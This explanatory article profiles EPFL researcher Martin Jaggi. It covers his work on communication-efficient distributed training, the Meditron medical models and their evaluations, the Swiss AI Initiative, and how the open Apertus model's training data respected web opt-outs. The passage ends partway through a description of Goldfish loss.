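# Martin Jaggi and the case for open, publicly built language models

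## Jaggi's early research: training one model across many machines, 2011 to 2023

Martin Jaggi is a machine learning researcher at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, and one of the leaders of Apertus, a large language model that Swiss public institutions built and released with the means to rebuild it. Jaggi earned a doctorate in machine learning and optimization at ETH Zurich in 2011, then held postdoctoral posts in Zurich, Berkeley and Paris, according to EPFL's *Martin Jaggi*. EPFL announced Jaggi's appointment as an assistant professor in 2016 (*Martin Jaggi named Tenure Track Assistant Professor in IC*). Now an associate professor, Jaggi heads EPFL's Machine Learning and Optimization Laboratory, whose projects include Meditron, a pair of medical language models (EPFL Center for Digital Trust, *Meditron*).

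"Open" has several meanings in AI, and much of Jaggi's later public argument depends on the differences between them. A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, which it learns in training and which determine the text it produces. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude models, withholds the weights, training data and training code, so people can use the model only through a service. The developer of an open-weight model, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, lets anyone download the weights, and therefore run and alter the model, but does not disclose the training data. A fully open model comes with its weights, its training code and either the data or the means to reconstruct it. Apertus, now at version 1.5, is fully open. The Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme behind it, says on its home page, *Apertus*, that outsiders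 can reproduce the model's data, code, weights and methods.

Before 2023 Jaggi worked mostly on how to train one model across many machines when communication between them is slow. The problem is technical, but it has political consequences. If a large model can only be trained in one enormous data centre, only those who own or rent such a place can make one.

### Gradient descent and the Frank-Wolfe method

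Training a model means changing its weights, step by step, so that its error on example data falls. The gradient is the list of small changes, one per weight, that describes how the error responds. Writing x for the weights, g for the gradient and γ for a small number called the step size, each step is

x ← x − γg

Computing g over all the data would take too long, so each step uses a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

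Jaggi's doctoral work concerned problems in which the answer has to stay inside a permitted set, for instance lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. A plain gradient step can leave the set. The usual repair is to move the point back to the nearest permitted one, and for some sets this costs more than the step itself. Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published a way round it in 1956. At step k, their method finds the point s in the permitted set D that would be best if the function f were a flat slope with its current gradient ∇f(x), and then goes part of the way there:

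s = the point of D that minimizes ⟨s, ∇f(x)⟩

x ← (1 − γ)x + γs, with γ = 2/(k + 2)

The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. D must be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two permitted points stays inside it, so a mixture of x and s is also permitted.

What did Jaggi add to a method from 1956? By Jaggi's own account, less than one might think. In the published thesis chapters, Jaggi (2011), in *Convex Optimization without Projection Steps*, describes the work as mostly a review and generalization, and gives earlier authors credit for the techniques of proof. Jaggi (2013), in *Revisiting Frank-Wolfe*, then set out the general theory. Its most useful piece is a certificate of quality, the duality gap:

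g(x) = the largest value of ⟨x − s, ∇f(x)⟩ over all s in D

When f is convex (bowl-shaped), this gap is never smaller than the true remaining error, and it can be computed without knowing the right answer. Take f(x) = x₁² + x₂² over pairs that sum to 1. At the point (2/3, 1/3) the gap is 4/9, while the true error is only 1/18. The gap can therefore be much larger than the error, but a user can safely stop once the gap is small enough. Jaggi proved that, on any bounded convex set, the method brings the gap down to any target ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, even if each sub-problem is solved only roughly. Each step mixes at most one new corner of the set into the answer, so the number of corners also grows at most in proportion to 1/ε. Jaggi showed that in the worst case no answer built from fewer than about 1/ε corners can reach error ε.

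### Talking less often

The standard way to train on many machines gives each one a copy of the model and its own batch of examples. Each machine computes a gradient, the machines average their gradients, and all of them take the same step, then repeat. Averaging is slow because the machines have to send their gradients over a network. A gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, so for 8 billion weights at two bytes each it fills 16 gigabytes, which takes about 13 seconds to send once over a 10-gigabit link. Even a tiny message is slow to send compared with reading from a computer's own memory. *Communication-Efficient Distributed Dual Coordinate Ascent* (Jaggi, Smith and colleagues, 2014) gives figures of around 100 nanoseconds for a memory read and around 250,000 for sending something over a standard network.

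Jaggi and Virginia Smith, then at Berkeley, contributed equally to that paper, whose method is called CoCoA. It applies to fairly simple models, such as logistic regression and support vector machines, where a prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. CoCoA uses a form of the training problem that has one variable per training example, which sets how strongly that example affects the weights. It splits the examples and their variables among the machines, so no two machines change the same variable. Each machine improves its own variables for a while, with each update building immediately on the last. It then sends a coordinator a single list of the resulting changes to the weights, while the training examples stay on the machine. The coordinator averages the lists from all the machines.

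With H local improvements per round, CoCoA needs H times fewer messages than a method that communicates after each one. The machines' separate improvements can conflict, but under the paper's theorem the guaranteed speed falls with the number of machines, whereas the guarantees for ordinary batch methods fall with the size of the batch, which is usually far larger than the number of machines. In experiments, CoCoA reached the same accuracy on average 25 times as fast as leading batch methods. Its lead over versions of SGD that also worked locally was smaller. *CoCoA* (2016), a more general treatment, compared the method with a wider range of alternatives on four support vector machine problems, and CoCoA came first on all of them.

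The theorem assumes convexity, which neural networks lack. The corresponding method for neural networks is local SGD, in which each machine takes several SGD steps on its own copy of the model before the machines average their weights. Others had proposed this years earlier. In *Don't Use Large Mini-Batches, Use Local SGD* (2018), Lin, Patel and colleagues, with Jaggi as last author, measured its effect on speed and accuracy by training a small image classifier on 16 graphics processors (GPUs). Averaging after every step gave at best 92.48% accuracy on new images. Averaging after every second step gave 92.57% and ran 1.76 times as fast. With eight steps between averages, the speedup rose to 2.59 times, but accuracy fell to 91.2%.

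Letting the machines work alone for a few steps does no harm, but longer stretches make the model less accurate. Lin and colleagues found that much of this damage happens early in training. They proposed post-local SGD, in which the machines average after every step at first and work alone for several steps at a time only in the later phase. In their illustration with 16 local steps, this method reached 93% accuracy on new images.

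### Sending smaller messages

Another way to reduce communication is to send less each time, such as only the sign of each gradient entry or only the few largest entries. This can go badly wrong, as Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019) show with a simple example in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*. In it, a random gradient equals 4 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. The gradient averages +1/4 but its sign averages −1/2, so SGD drifts in the right direction while a method that uses only signs drifts in the wrong one.

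Their remedy, error feedback, is bookkeeping. Each machine keeps a memory e of whatever it has failed to send so far. At every step it adds e to the new update, compresses the total, sends the result, and puts the remainder back into e. Take a gradient that is always (3, 1), a step size of 1, and a rule that only the larger entry may go out. Without memory the machine sends the 3 for ever, and the second weight never moves. With memory the steps run as follows (at the tie in step 3 the first entry goes):

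| Step | New gradient plus memory | Sent | Left in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (3, 2) | (3, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 3 | (3, 3) | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| 4 | (3, 4) | (0, 4) | (3, 0) |

At the fourth step, the machine sends the second entry's accumulated 4. It has now sent (9, 4) and still holds (3, 0), which together equal four full gradients. The information is delayed but not lost, and if the error surface is smooth, a slightly stale gradient is nearly as good as a fresh one. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that SGD with error feedback converges at the same rate as full SGD once training has run long enough, provided each message carries at least some fixed fraction of the signal. They credit the idea to earlier engineers, who had used it for speech recognition without a general theory.

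*PowerSGD* (Vogels, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2019) puts error feedback to practical use. The gradient of one layer of a neural network is a table of numbers, or matrix, M. PowerSGD approximates M by the product of two thin matrices, P and the transpose of Q (Q with its rows and columns swapped). P and Q each have r columns, where r is the rank of the approximation. The machines compute P = MQ using Q from the previous step, average their results, and make the columns of P perpendicular to each other. Then they compute a new Q from M and P and average that. For a 4096 × 4096 gradient at rank 4, each machine sends 4 × (4096 + 4096) = 32,768 numbers instead of 16,777,216, a 512-fold reduction.

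PowerSGD resembles the Frank-Wolfe work in that both replace the standard tool, a full matrix decomposition, with a few multiplications that work well enough. In the PowerSGD experiments, a full decomposition of the gradients took 673 milliseconds, while a complete rank-2 PowerSGD step, including communication among 16 workers, took 105 milliseconds.

The main language experiment trained a recurrent neural network on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, using 16 GPUs in eight machines on a 10-gigabit network. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the next word, so lower is better. An epoch is one pass through the data.

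| Method | Perplexity on new text | Data sent per epoch | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, full gradients | 91 | 7,730 MB | 300 ms |
| PowerSGD, rank 1 | 102 | 25 MB | 131 ms |
| PowerSGD, rank 2 | 93 | 38 MB | 141 ms |
| PowerSGD, rank 4 | 91 | 64 MB | 134 ms |

At rank 4, the model performed as well as one trained with full gradients, with 120 times less traffic and 55% less time per batch. On an image classifier, where communication had taken up a smaller share of the time, the same rank reduced the time per batch by only 16%.

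The image experiments also showed that compression can slow training. Sending only the largest gradient entries cut traffic from 1,023 to 32 megabytes per epoch but raised the time per batch from 312 to 444 milliseconds. Full gradients can be added together in pairs as they travel through the network, but lists of the largest entries cannot, because each machine picks different ones. PowerSGD's thin matrices can be added this way, which is most of the reason it is faster.

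*From PowerSGD to PowerSGD+* (2025) proves that PowerSGD can fail to converge, and offers a corrected version. This does not contradict the theorem on error feedback, which applies only when compression preserves a fixed fraction of the signal. PowerSGD may not meet that condition because it reuses an old Q, which may no longer suit the new gradient. The measured results are still valid for the particular networks tested.

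### Talking only to neighbours

All of these methods still average across all machines, usually through a coordinator or a tightly organized network. In decentralized training, each machine exchanges messages with a few neighbours instead, and information spreads through the group like gossip, with no central coordinator. In a ring, each machine has two neighbours however large the group is, while a central coordinator would have to receive messages from every machine.

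In a gossip algorithm, if each machine compresses its weights by rounding them before sending them, the rounding errors never die away, and the group hovers around the right average without settling on it. Koloskova, Stich and Jaggi (2019) solved this with CHOCO-SGD, in *Decentralized Stochastic Optimization and Gossip Algorithms with Compressed Communication*. Each machine i keeps its true weights xᵢ and a public copy x̂ᵢ, which its neighbours also store. It sends only a compressed version of the difference xᵢ − x̂ᵢ, which it and its neighbours use to update the public copy. Each machine then moves its true weights towards agreement with its neighbours' public copies. As the group converges, the differences shrink to zero, and so do the compression errors.

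For n machines after T steps, the guaranteed error on strongly convex problems is of the order

1/(nT) + 1/(Tδ²ω)²

where ω is the quality of the compression (1 means none) and δ measures how well connected the network is. The first term is what a central coordinator would achieve. Koloskova and colleagues conclude that compression and network shape matter only mildly, and in their experiments on a ring they cut communication by a factor of 100. The formula by itself is less reassuring for large groups. On a ring δ shrinks roughly as 1/n². With no compression, and ignoring the constants that such formulas leave out, the second term falls below the first after about 38,000 steps for ten machines, but only after some 30 trillion for a hundred. Real training may well do much better than a worst-case bound. Still, nobody should read this result as a promise that a hundred universities in a circle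 can match a data centre.

By 2020 there were many such schemes, each with its own proof. *A Unified Theory of Decentralized SGD with Changing Topology and Local Updates* (Koloskova, Loizou and colleagues, 2020) covered a large family of them with one analysis. Anastasia Koloskova and Sebastian Stich contributed equally to the paper, and Jaggi was a co-author. The analysis lets the network change at every step. A step without communication is then a step in which the network has no links, so local SGD becomes a special case of gossip. The analysis requires only that disagreement among the machines shrinks on average over some number of steps, rather than at every step.

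### When the data cannot move

One member of that family is federated learning, which uses a star network. Hospitals or phones keep their data and send only model updates to a central server. The typical difficulty is that the participants' data differ. Suppose the model has a single weight x, and one hospital's error is x² while another's is 9(x − 10)². Their combined error is lowest at x = 9. But if each hospital trains alone until its own error is lowest, the first ends at 0 and the second at 10, and the average is 5. Researchers call this client drift. Koloskova and colleagues show how the convergence rate depends on the differences between participants, and find that the drift vanishes for models with enough weights to fit all the participants' data at once.

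The first author of SCAFFOLD (2020), the best-known correction for drift, was Jaggi's doctoral student Sai Praneeth Karimireddy. Jaggi is not an author, although the method is sometimes credited to his group as a whole. Each participant in SCAFFOLD estimates how its own usual direction differs from the group's and corrects each local step by that difference. Jaggi co-wrote the successor, Mime, in which participants also apply a momentum term (a running average of past gradients) that the server computes from the whole group. He also co-wrote *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a long survey of the field with several dozen authors.

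A single bad participant can also ruin an average. If nine machines report 1 and a tenth, broken or hostile, reports 1,000, the average is 100.9. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2021), Karimireddy, Lie He and Jaggi showed that existing defences against such "Byzantine" participants could fail even with no attacker present. They also showed that attackers who cheat only slightly, but in the same direction every round, can go unnoticed and eventually wreck the model. In their method, the server starts from the previous round's result and pulls any report too far from it back to a set distance. If the previous result was 1 and the limit is 2, the report of 1,000 counts as 3 and the average is 1.2. Each participant also sends a running average of its recent gradients. Honest noise largely cancels out in that average but a steady bias does not, so small, persistent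 cheating is harder to hide. The guarantee assumes that most participants are honest and that their data are similar. If the data differ, an honest participant, such as a hospital with unusual patients, can look a lot like an attacker.

Disco, a platform from Jaggi's laboratory, lets people train a model together in an ordinary web browser. A data holder opens a training task and selects local files, and the browser trains on them on that machine. It sends only model updates, either to a server or directly to the other participants, so a few clinics could build a shared model without pooling records or writing code. This does not guarantee privacy, because the training process itself may leak information about other people's data, as Koloskova and colleagues noted in 2019. Jaggi still works on the problem, and ML Anthology's *Jaggi, Martin* lists a 2026 paper of his on language models that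 memorize private text during federated learning.

The team trained Apertus conventionally, on a single supercomputer called Alps. In Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026), Thomas Schulthess, director of the centre that operates Alps, counts the model among the machine's first successes. The communication problem that Jaggi spent a decade on is much less pressing inside one building with very fast links. Decentralized methods remain an option for institutions without a machine like Alps, but they are so far untried at the scale of Apertus.

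Jaggi's teaching has probably reached more people than any single algorithm. The laboratory makes the materials for its EPFL course on optimization for machine learning public online, and Jaggi won a teaching award in 2021. Of the people who worked on the papers above, EPFL lists Karimireddy as faculty at the University of Southern California, Koloskova at the University of Zurich, Tao Lin at Westlake University and Stich, a former postdoc, at the German research centre CISPA. Thijs Vogels went to Microsoft Research.

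## Meditron and the founding of the Swiss AI Initiative, 2023 to 2026

Jaggi's laboratory had worked on language for years before it helped to build a large language model. Sent2Vec (2017), by Matteo Pagliardini, Prakhar Gupta and Jaggi, turns a sentence into a list of numbers by averaging the lists for its words and short phrases, so that a computer can compare sentences by meaning. In 2019 Jean-Baptiste Cordonnier, Andreas Loukas and Jaggi proved that self-attention, the operation a language model uses to weigh tokens against each other, can reproduce any convolution, the sliding filter then standard in image recognition. Landmark Attention (2023), by Amirkeivan Mohtashami and Jaggi, marks each block of a long text with an extra token so that the model can fetch only the relevant blocks. DenseFormer (2024) feeds each layer of a model a weighted average of all earlier layers' outputs, which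 lets the model match the performance of deeper ones. QuaRot (2024), led by Saleh Ashkboos of ETH Zurich and co-written by Jaggi, rotates a model's internal numbers so that none is extremely large and each can be stored in four bits.

### Adapting Llama 2 to medicine

In November 2023 a team at EPFL released Meditron in two sizes, with 7 and 70 billion weights. The team started with Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, and continued its pretraining on medical text (Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues, *MEDITRON-70B*, 2023). The model is still trained to predict the next token, but its weights adjust to the new material. This takes far less computation than starting from random weights, because the model already has grammar and general knowledge.

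The medical corpus contained 48.1 billion tokens. Nearly all of it came from research papers, about 5 million in full and some 16 million others as abstracts only. Unusually, it also included 46,469 clinical guidelines, which advise doctors on how to handle a given condition, from 16 sources including the World Health Organization and the Red Cross. The guidelines supplied only 113 million tokens, about a quarter of 1% of the total. The team also mixed in 1% general text, because a model trained only on new material tends to lose what it learned earlier.

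The team trained the large version on 128 GPUs in a campus cluster with fairly slow links between machines. Jaggi's earlier research dealt with such conditions, but here the team relied mainly on how it divided the work. Splitting the calculations within a layer takes the most communication, so the eight GPUs inside each machine shared that work. The machines formed two groups of eight. Each group held one copy of the model, with different layers on different machines, so only two copies had to average their gradients. The cluster processed 40,200 tokens a second, at which speed one pass over the training text takes about thirteen and a half days.

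To find out what the medical pretraining had added, Hernández Cano and colleagues gave Llama 2 and Meditron the same extra training on sample questions and compared them. The test was four sets of multiple-choice questions: US medical licensing exam-style questions (MedQA), Indian medical entrance exam questions, questions about research abstracts (PubMedQA), and the medical parts of a general exam collection. The table shows average accuracy in per cent for the 70-billion-parameter versions.

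| Way of answering | Llama 2 | Meditron |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 67.2 | 69.0 |
| Reason in writing first | 68.7 | 69.7 |
| Majority vote of five reasoned answers | 69.2 | 72.0 |

Training on 48 billion tokens of medical text raised the large Meditron's exam scores by one to three points, so most of its performance came from the Meta model it was built on. The smaller Meditron gained more, rising from 53.2 to 57.5.

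Meditron's comparison with closed models drew attention. The team reported that Meditron scored, on average, within 5% of GPT-4 and within 10% of Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model. On PubMedQA it beat GPT-4 and came within 0.2 points of Med-PaLM 2. These figures describe the models of 2023, and closed models have improved greatly since. The team also took the closed models' scores from other papers rather than testing the models side by side. *MEDITRON: Open Medical Foundation Models Adapted for Clinical Practice* (Chen, Romanou and colleagues, April 2024), a revised account, reported smaller gaps of 1.7 and 5.5 points on three of the tests. Part of the improvement probably came from taking the majority of 20 answers instead of five.

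### Jaggi's argument for stress testing

Several laboratories collaborated on Meditron. EPFL named Antoine Bosselut, who heads its natural language processing laboratory, as principal investigator, and Mary-Anne Hartley, a medical doctor, as leader of the medical work. Jaggi supervised the project with them, and Chen and colleagues also credit him with work on management, implementation, strategy and writing.

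At Meditron's release, Jaggi argued that openness makes a medical model safer. "We want researchers to stress test our model," he said in EPFL's announcement. He expected their improvements to make it more reliable during the long process of real-world validation, and added that none of this is possible with closed models from big technology companies.

The argument is right about the weights. Anyone who has them can put thousands of awkward questions to a model on a private machine, retrain it where it fails, and publish the repaired version. A customer of a closed service can only ask the questions. Jaggi also said the team was transparent about the data it had used, but this was true only of the data EPFL had added. *Fully Open Meditron* (Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues, 2026) points out that Meta never disclosed the training data of Llama 2. Meta put that data at two trillion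 tokens, so the documented medical text was little more than 2% of what Meditron was trained on. If Meditron gave a dangerous answer, an outsider often could not trace it to a source. Nor could anyone rule out that Meta's data already contained exam questions from the benchmarks.

Openness also helps people with worse intentions or lower standards. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues concede that others can reuse the recipe for their later model without repeating the audits. The team's 2023 paper did at least carry a warning at the front, advising against medical use without much more adaptation and testing, including randomized controlled trials in real practice.

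### Sixteen physicians and 244 questions

The model's developers ran its first serious stress test. Chen and colleagues recruited sixteen physicians with a median of 14 years in practice and experience in seventeen countries, including Switzerland, Tanzania and Madagascar. The physicians wrote questions meant to trip the model up, and kept the 244 that a majority of the panel judged relevant. Some questions were about practices that guidelines had since abandoned. Others were vague, like one about an imaginary patient with "sugar pressure problems", or were based on a prejudice, such as whether black patients need thicker sutures, and a few were outright requests for ways to hurt someone.

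Meditron 70B wrote fifteen answers to a question and picked the one most consistent with the rest. The physicians saw two answers chosen this way for each question. They knew an AI system had written them, but not which system. Between seven and thirteen physicians scored each answer on 17 criteria, using a five-point scale.

| Group of criteria | Positive ratings |
|---|---|
| Communication | 92.2% |
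| Fairness | 90% |
| Medical accuracy | 84.7% |
| Safety | 83.5% |
| Interpretation (trust and confidence) | 76% |

Completeness was the weakest criterion, at 70%. In a closing survey, 87% of the panel placed the model at or above the level of a medical resident. But the physicians also judged that 9% of the answers could cause severe harm if followed exactly. That figure is hard to apply to ordinary use because the questions were deliberately difficult, which raises it, while real patients get confused in ways no panel anticipated.

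The panel rated no other model and no human doctor, so there is no baseline for the 84.7% accuracy score, and the people who set the questions also marked the answers. Each exchange ended after one reply, and many of the errors arose because the model answered without checking which country the patient was in. The study also could not show how the model affects patient outcomes. An answer that satisfies a physician reviewing it may make no difference on a ward, or may make things worse if a tired doctor trusts it when they shouldn't. Measuring the effect would require comparing patients whose doctors use the model with patients whose doctors do not.

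### Later versions and a test from outside

Sallinen, Solergibert and colleagues (2025) built *Llama-3-Meditron* on Meta's newer Llama 3.1, which was still only open-weight, and again made a small and a 70-billion-parameter version. They added textbooks to the corpus and trained the model on artificial multi-turn conversations, which the physicians' complaints had shown were needed.

Jaggi had invited outsiders to test Meditron, and a group at Lausanne University Hospital did so with two small models of this third generation. Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026), in *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, ran them on the hospital's own machines, using real French patient records that hospital rules forbid sending to an outside service. The hospital could not have run this test on a closed model. When six models translated 20 discharge letters into English, Microsoft's Phi-4 came first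 on an automatic measure of meaning, and the Meditron built on Phi-4 came last. Clinicians found invented content in 55% of that Meditron's translations. None of the six models was good enough at summarizing letters or supporting clinical decisions, so small size was probably part of the problem. But the medical training also seems to have damaged Phi-4's ability to translate.

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found a similar result with the larger model. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Meditron did slightly better than its base model on exam questions, but its score for following instructions fell from 84.7 to 58.0. It also did worse than unadapted Llama 3.1 on HealthBench, an OpenAI test that grades free-form answers to health questions against criteria written by physicians.

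### Fully Open Meditron

By 2026 there were fully open base models, so Meditron no longer had to build on one that was only partly open. Xavier Theimer-Lienhard, a doctoral student, led the work in Hartley's laboratory, LiGHT, supervised by Hartley, David Sasu and Lars Klein. Jaggi is not an author, but he co-leads Apertus, one of the base models, and helps to run the Swiss AI Initiative, which supplied computing time and money.

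This time the team skipped continued pretraining and took models that could already follow instructions, then trained them on 601,519 medical questions with answers, about 150 million tokens. Roughly a third came from eight public collections. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote the rest: new exam questions, questions based on the 46,469 guidelines, and open-ended cases. Where the correct answer was known, the team had the model try up to eight times to reach it. They also removed training items that overlapped too closely with the test questions. Four physicians reviewed the instructions for generating questions but saw only three sample items of each type.

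Adapting the 70-billion Apertus took 32 GPUs less than seven hours. The table gives HealthBench scores, as graded by a Chinese open-weight model, Qwen3-235B.

| Base model | Openness | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | fully open | 43.7 | 51.9 |
| Apertus 8B | fully open | 31.6 | 45.4 |
| OLMo 2 32B | fully open | 31.0 | 44.0 |
| EuroLLM 22B | fully open | 43.7 | 46.2 |
| EuroLLM 9B | fully open | 23.0 | 37.5 |
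| Gemma 3 27B | open-weight | 57.5 | 58.0 |

Google's Gemma 3 scored highest after the same adaptation, beating MedGemma, Google's own medical version of Gemma, which scored 55.9. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues plot closed models on a chart but don't print their scores, so the paper doesn't give the exact gap to the best closed models. Even without EPFL's adaptation, and with well under half as many weights, Gemma 3 scored higher than the adapted Apertus 70B. On MedQA, the adapted Apertus reached 68.6%, MedGemma 86.1% and gpt-oss-120b 88.3%. The EPFL recipe improved weak models a good deal but strong ones hardly at all, which suggests that the base model now limits how well a fully open medical model can perform.

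The medical training lowered Apertus 70B's score for following instructions from 64.7 to 41.0. The team brought it back to 61.9 by mixing in 10% general training data, and they write that this largely preserves the medical gains. That is fair for exam questions, but in their own figures the HealthBench gain almost disappears. With a smaller grading model, unadapted Apertus scored 32.3, the medical version 40.1, and the version with general data 32.6.

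AI graders are also poor judges of safety. In a separate test, the team had eight AI models compare pairs of answers to clinical cases, and all eight preferred the adapted Apertus 70B to the original. But when the team checked its method against 204 human raters, the humans scored their preferred answers 0.76 points higher for harmlessness on a five-point scale, while the AI judge's gap was only 0.03. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues therefore say the method cannot be used as evidence that a model is safe to deploy.

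"Fully open" also needs a small qualification, because OpenAI has not disclosed the training data of gpt-oss-120b, which generated most of the medical examples. Anyone can read those examples, which is a large improvement on Llama 2, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell where the claims in them came from.

The trials called for in the 2023 warning have not yet produced results. According to EPFL, the team is preparing a multi-year study, MED.USE, at sites from Switzerland to Tanzania, to see whether doctors follow the models' advice and what then happens to patients.

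### The Swiss AI Initiative and Alps

A campus cluster was too small to train a fully open base model of Apertus's size. ETH Zurich and EPFL launched the Swiss AI Initiative on 4 December 2023, days after the first Meditron appeared, to make such models possible. More than 75 professors signed up, and Jaggi was one of the researchers who steered the initiative. The launch statement, EPFL's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI* (2024), contained much of the case that Jaggi later made in public. In it, Christian Wolfrum, ETH Zurich's vice president for research, argued that science should lead in AI and not leave the field to a few multinationals.

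The initiative's main asset was Alps, the new supercomputer at ETH Zurich's Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in Lugano. Alps has more than 10,000 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each combining a GPU with an ordinary processor. That is about 80 times as many GPUs as the Meditron project had in 2023, and they are newer. Scientists in many fields share the machine.

The ten million GPU hours often mentioned in accounts of the Swiss AI Initiative were its starting budget, not a yearly allowance. The launch statement spread them over the following 12 months, and the initiative describes them as the commitment for a first phase that ran until September 2024. Ten million hours is about 11% of what 10,000 GPUs can deliver in a year, or some 240 times the GPU hours that one pass over Meditron's training text took on the older chips. In 2025, EPFL's *A language model built for the public good* put the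 yearly figure at over 20 million.

The initiative's budget is modest. The ETH Board, which oversees both universities, allocated 20 million Swiss francs for 2025 to 2028, or 5 million a year, according to its announcement *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. The universities and outside partners contribute additional funding. The initiative also receives computing time on Alps, which is scarcer than money for training large models. The same announcement introduced the Swiss National AI Institute, which the two universities run jointly and which now operates the initiative.

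Part of the computing time goes to other researchers through open calls. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* lists the amount as 10 to 20 million GPU hours for 2025 and the same for 2026. Projects that want more than 500,000 hours can apply twice a year. They must have a key member from the universities and institutes under the ETH Board and produce something open. Fully Open Meditron was one of the initiative's projects.

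A steering committee sets the strategy and allocates resources. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Organization* lists six voting members, three from each university: Jaggi, Bosselut and Pascal Frossard for EPFL, and Ana Klimovic, Andreas Krause and Siddhartha Mishra for ETH Zurich. The supercomputing centre sends a non-voting observer. Jaggi and Bosselut were also on the earlier, smaller committee. They lead the initiative's work on advanced language models with Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, so they help to allocate the computing time that their own project uses. Klimovic and Mishra do the same for projects of their own. This is common in academic consortia, where the people who understand the proposals are usually the ones making them, but it means that the committee is not an independent check on whether Apertus deserves its share.

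## How Apertus was built, 2024 to 2025

In September 2025 EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus (Latin for "open") in two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion weights. Both models were trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it not in English. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use them, including commercially. The team also published its training code, intermediate copies of the weights and the scripts that rebuild the training data.

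Jaggi, Bosselut and Schlag led the project. The technical report, *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025), has about a hundred authors, some of whom had worked on Meditron. In the Swiss AI Initiative's release statement, Jaggi called the model a "blueprint" for trustworthy, inclusive and sovereign AI, where "sovereign" means that a country can run and change it without depending on a foreign supplier.

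### Applying opt-outs to old text

A website can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Most public training datasets come from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that goes back to 2008. Its crawler obeys robots.txt as the file stands on the day of the visit. If a newspaper blocked AI crawlers in 2023, its articles from 2015 may therefore still be in the datasets. The Apertus team applied the newer wishes to the older text:

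1. It ranked websites by how much text they contributed to two large public collections, FineWeb (English) and FineWeb-2 (other languages), and took the top million from each.
2. It fetched each site's robots.txt as of January 2025. Some sites were on both lists and others had gone offline, so this produced fewer than two million files.
3. It looked in each file for rules against AI crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot.
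4. It deleted whatever the file now blocked from all crawls between 2013 and 2024.

This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens. Where a site had no readable file, the team treated its text as usable. Opt-outs made after January 2025 came too late for this version.

The filter also works by web address, so it misses copies on other sites. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) looked for documents that shared a run of 50 tokens with a *New York Times* article. Filtering reduced the share of these documents in an English dataset only from 0.354% to 0.267%. Many of the remaining matches were articles that blogs and other sites had republished.

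The team also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers. This filter would have missed names and home addresses because they have no fixed format. In nine languages, the team dropped the 5% of web documents that a classifier rated most toxic.

### What the opt-outs cost

Jaggi, Bosselut and Schlag jointly supervised the study by Fan and colleagues, which measured how much performance a model loses when its training data respects opt-outs. The researchers trained small models of 1.5 billion weights from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. They trained one on the full dataset and another on a version filtered to respect opt-outs. For a third, they also removed 1,158 news sites from the filtered version to simulate a future in which every news publisher opts out.

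On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the three models averaged 42.5%, 42.8% and 42.6%. The filtered model's small lead comes entirely from one test, WinoGrande, without which it trails by only 0.3 points. But models this small scored barely above guessing on several of the tests, so the tests were unlikely to reveal a loss from filtering. In a separate set of factual questions, the filtered model did noticeably worse on facts from tables and lists and on questions designed to mislead.

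The second experiment started from a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of filtered text. Fan and colleagues trained it on 100 billion more, with or without the blocked sites from one field. Adding back news or science sites made no clear difference. Adding back medical sites raised the score on PubMedQA, the research-abstract test also used for Meditron, from 61.4% to 63.0%. It also raised the score on a set of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. The medical sites may have made a difference partly because more text had been blocked, about 10 billion tokens compared with 1 billion for the news sites.

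The study supports only the conclusion that, in January 2025, a small general-purpose model lost little by respecting opt-outs. Fan and colleagues recommend respecting them, but say the loss could be greater for larger models or if many more sites opt out.

Copyright filtering reduced performance more in post-training, where the team removed example conversations whose licences did not clearly allow redistribution and commercial use. In a trial with the 8-billion-parameter model, Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this lowered average scores by about 6%. On one version of MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, accuracy fell from 51% to 25%. The team accepted the lower scores for the sake of responsible development.

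The team says it designed its filters to comply with the EU AI Act's rules on data, and the release statement says it developed Apertus with "due consideration" of the Act's transparency obligations. These are the developers' own descriptions, not a regulator's ruling on whether Apertus complies. The technical report also cites a legal assessment under Swiss law by David Rosenthal and Livio Veraldi of the law firm Vischer, but both advised the project.

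### Goldfish loss

A language model can learn some passages so well that it recites them, which is a problem if they are private or under copyright. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, proposed a simple remedy. In ordinary training, the model predicts every token from the ones before it, and the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) averages over all of these predictions. The Goldfish loss skips some of them:

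L = −(1/|G|) Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

P is the probability the model gave to the correct token xᵢ. Gᵢ is 1 if the token counts and 0 if it does not, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. The model still reads the skipped tokens as context for later ones, but it is not trained to produce them.

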